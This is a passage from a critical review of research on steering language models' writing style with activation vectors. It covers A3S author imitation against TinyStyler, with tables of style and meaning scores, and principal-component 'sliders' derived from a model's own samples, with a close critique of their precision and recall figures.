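The vector for figurative language alone reaches 95 percent of the best merged score, and on another measure of style, StyleDistance, it scores slightly higher than the merged vector (0.761 against 0.753). The researchers used these same texts to choose the four aspects, which favours the merged vector. With all seven aspects, the merging rule does slightly worse than averaging the vectors, although preventing cancellation should matter more with more aspects.

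The big improvement comes from replacing neutral rewrites with opposite ones. Many of the samples are slangy Reddit comments, so the opposite in figurative language is often flowery prose. This is probably much further from the sample than a neutral version is, which would make the resulting vector longer. Since the search tried no strength above 1, the vector from neutral rewrites may have been too weak, and its high meaning score fits this explanation.

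Figurative language, perspective and structure are also the aspects that the rewrites isolated worst. A rewrite that changes many things at once may work well because it comes closer to reversing the author's whole style. If so, the results are better evidence for choosing a strong contrast than for dividing style into aspects.

### Comparison with other methods

The main tests used Reddit comments, tweets and longer texts. These are the results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. LUAR is another network that recognises authors, and the style scores here run from 0 to 1:

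| Texts | Method | LUAR | StyleCAV | Meaning | Length relative to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Contrast with other authors | 0.651 | 0.512 | 0.729 | 2.24 |
| Reddit | Contrast with neutral rewrites | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.770 | 1.58 |
| Reddit | TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.735 | 4.40 |
| Reddit | A3S | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.821 | 1.26 |
| Tweets | Contrast with other authors | 0.727 | 0.503 | 0.714 | 2.08 |
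| Tweets | Contrast with neutral rewrites | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.707 | 1.20 |
| Tweets | TinyStyler | 0.727 | 0.811 | 0.746 | 2.33 |
| Tweets | A3S | 0.742 | 0.756 | 0.748 | 1.16 |
| Longer texts | Contrast with other authors | 0.665 | 0.648 | 0.813 | 0.94 |
| Longer texts | Contrast with neutral rewrites | 0.658 | 0.701 | 0.836 | 0.97 |
| Longer texts | TinyStyler | 0.628 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.32 |
| Longer texts | A3S | 0.674 | 0.715 | 0.863 | 1.00 |

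TinyStyler is a model trained specifically to imitate authors, partly on the same Reddit data. It does well on StyleCAV, but its inputs include style embeddings of the kind StyleCAV measures. Simply prompting a model to imitate the sample scored even higher on style, largely because the model copied phrases from it.

A3S beats the single vector from neutral rewrites on every measure in the table, but the gain in style is small, at most 0.023 on StyleCAV and 0.016 on LUAR. A3S also keeps the meaning somewhat better. In a separate comparison on Reddit texts, it used about six times as many tokens as the single vector. Most of them went to the 16 rewrites per author, which a researcher can store and reuse.

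Tran and colleagues predict that A3S should help less with formality, which is a single attribute, than with an author's whole style. Their results only partly support this. In Llama, A3S had a higher StyleCAV score than the neutral-rewrite vector by 0.12 on Reddit, 0.20 on tweets and 0.02 on longer texts. For formality, the gain was less than 0.01 when the target was formal but 0.32 when it was informal, which was larger than the gain for any of the authors. A3S may be especially good at making text casual, because its vectors contrast casual human writing with a model's polished prose.

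The human evaluation compared A3S only with TinyStyler. Annotators judged the 70 shortest Reddit examples, with three people per example. They preferred A3S in 114 of the 185 untied judgments (61.6 percent, with a confidence interval of 53 to 70 percent). GPT-4.1 preferred A3S more often, in 71 percent of untied comparisons on Reddit, 81 percent on tweets and 94 percent on longer texts. TinyStyler cut the longer texts to a third of their length, which explains the last figure. These comparisons show that A3S competes well with a trained system, but they do not test whether several directions work better than one.

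The sample outputs also show that exaggerating a style can produce a high style score. In one source text, a footballer is described as "practically untouchable", which becomes "PRACtically UNTACHOOL!!!!!" in the steered version. The author's sample contains capitals and stretched words, but none as garbled as this. In another example, the output drops the source's argument that a manager still has plans for a player and adds "lol" twice.

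### Directions from a model's own samples

Mallavarapu and Gu start from a prompt instead of an author. They randomly sample 30 answers to the same prompt from a model and average its second-to-last-layer activations over each answer. They take the first two principal components of these 30 averages, which are the two perpendicular directions along which the averages vary most. They steer the model both ways along each component and have a Llama model describe the difference between the two resulting texts in one word.

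For an announcement of a successful project launch, one component was labelled "Formality". Steering in one direction along it produced a message that began "Hey Team!", and steering in the opposite direction produced "Greetings esteemed colleagues". Principal components of labelled differences work poorly when something other than the target concept varies most. Here there is no target concept, and every answer follows the same prompt, so the subject varies less than in a general collection of texts.

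To check whether people want to control these dimensions, Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight annotators to name up to five "magic sliders" for each of 20 prompts. The annotators named 3.9 on average. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 72.8 percent of the method's labels matched a request (precision), averaged over nine repetitions of the sampling. The method recovered 43.6 percent of an annotator's requests (recall). The researchers calculate that recall could not exceed 51.7 percent with only two labels per prompt.

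In a second test, the annotators compared each component's label with texts from the component's two ends. They rated 75.6 percent of the labels 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy. The labels seem to describe the steered texts well, which is unsurprising because the Llama model chose them by reading such texts.

### How loose the matching was

A label counted as matching a request if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65. This allows "snarkiness" to match "sarcasm", which seems reasonable, but precision depends heavily on the threshold. In one run, it fell from 80 percent at a threshold of 0.4 to 62.5 percent at 0.65 and 47.5 percent at 0.75. Only 25 percent of the labels matched a request exactly.

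Precision also counts a label as correct if it matches a request from any of the eight annotators, who made 245 different requests, or about 12 per prompt. If an unrelated label had a 5 percent chance of matching each of 12 requests, it would match at least one of them 46 percent of the time. The study does not measure the real chance level, for example by comparing labels with requests for other prompts. This matters because answering the same prompt can make answers similar even when they express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), 20 to 32 percent of such pairs exceeded a similarity threshold of 0.8.

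The recall of 43.6 percent is hard to reconcile with the precision. It is 84 percent of the stated maximum, which assumes that each label can recover only one request per person. Under that assumption, about 84 percent of the labels must have matched a request by the average annotator, but only 72.8 percent matched a request by anyone. One label may often have counted for several requests, or the researchers may have calculated recall from the pooled answers. The second explanation would also account for recall being 55 percent of precision at every threshold they tried, since recall averaged over individual annotators would be unlikely to follow precision so exactly. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well two sliders would serve one particular writer.

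A comparison with text embeddings gives better evidence for using activations. When Mallavarapu and Gu applied principal component analysis to embeddings of the same 30 texts, precision fell to 38.4 percent and recall to 21.2 percent, and the components mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. However, the embedding model was trained mainly to capture meaning, so a model trained to capture style would have been a stronger baseline.

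### When formatting varies more than style

The method failed on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, where only 35.3 percent of the labels matched a request. The leading components mainly captured differences in format and structure. Mallavarapu and Gu call this "structural entanglement" and suggest that the model's training tied style to format.

A simpler explanation is that format varied more than style. Suppose bullet points cause a variance of 9 along one direction, answer length 6 along another and formality 4 along a third, all perpendicular. The first two components will then be bullet points and length, even though formality has its own direction. The researchers did not examine later components, so they cannot tell this case from true entanglement. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the first two components held only 25 to 41 percent of the variance in answers to the same prompt. Their figures come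 from text embeddings, but they suggest that two components may miss much of the variance in other models too.

### Sliders for writers

In a follow-up study, *DimSteer* (2026), Mallavarapu and Gu made sliders from up to three components per prompt and asked 16 people to revise drafts with them. All 16 said the sliders controlled things they wanted to change, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for these changes in a prompt. They took 3.2 minutes per task with the sliders and 5.7 when they wrote instructions to the model. But they were evenly split on which method they would use for their own writing.

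The sliders also changed qualities that their labels did not describe. When asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, participants gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7, which is not reliably above neutral. Principal components are perpendicular in activation space, but their effects on the text can still overlap. For a description of a night market, the three sliders were labelled "Vivid", "Sensational" and "Atmosphere", which a reader could easily confuse.

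It is also unclear how much the components contribute beyond what a chat model could suggest. Eight other people compared the components' slider labels with labels that a GPT-5.6 model proposed for the same prompts. They judged 81 percent of the component labels and 84 percent of the GPT-5.6 labels useful. More of the component labels were both useful and unexpected (29 against 17 percent), which is the better argument for sampling. The participants saw only the labels, so the test does not show which sliders would have worked better.

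Sampling has a more basic limit for imitating an author, because it finds only the features of style that the model varies without being asked. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems by 16 models and concluded that models can write diverse poems but tend not to, except when the prompt is rare or unusual. If none of the 30 samples contains a dash, no component can represent an author's frequent use of dashes. The opposite rewrites in A3S avoid this problem because they start from the author's own text. A researcher could combine the two methods by measuring where an author's text lies along each sampled component and steering toward that point, but neither study tried this.
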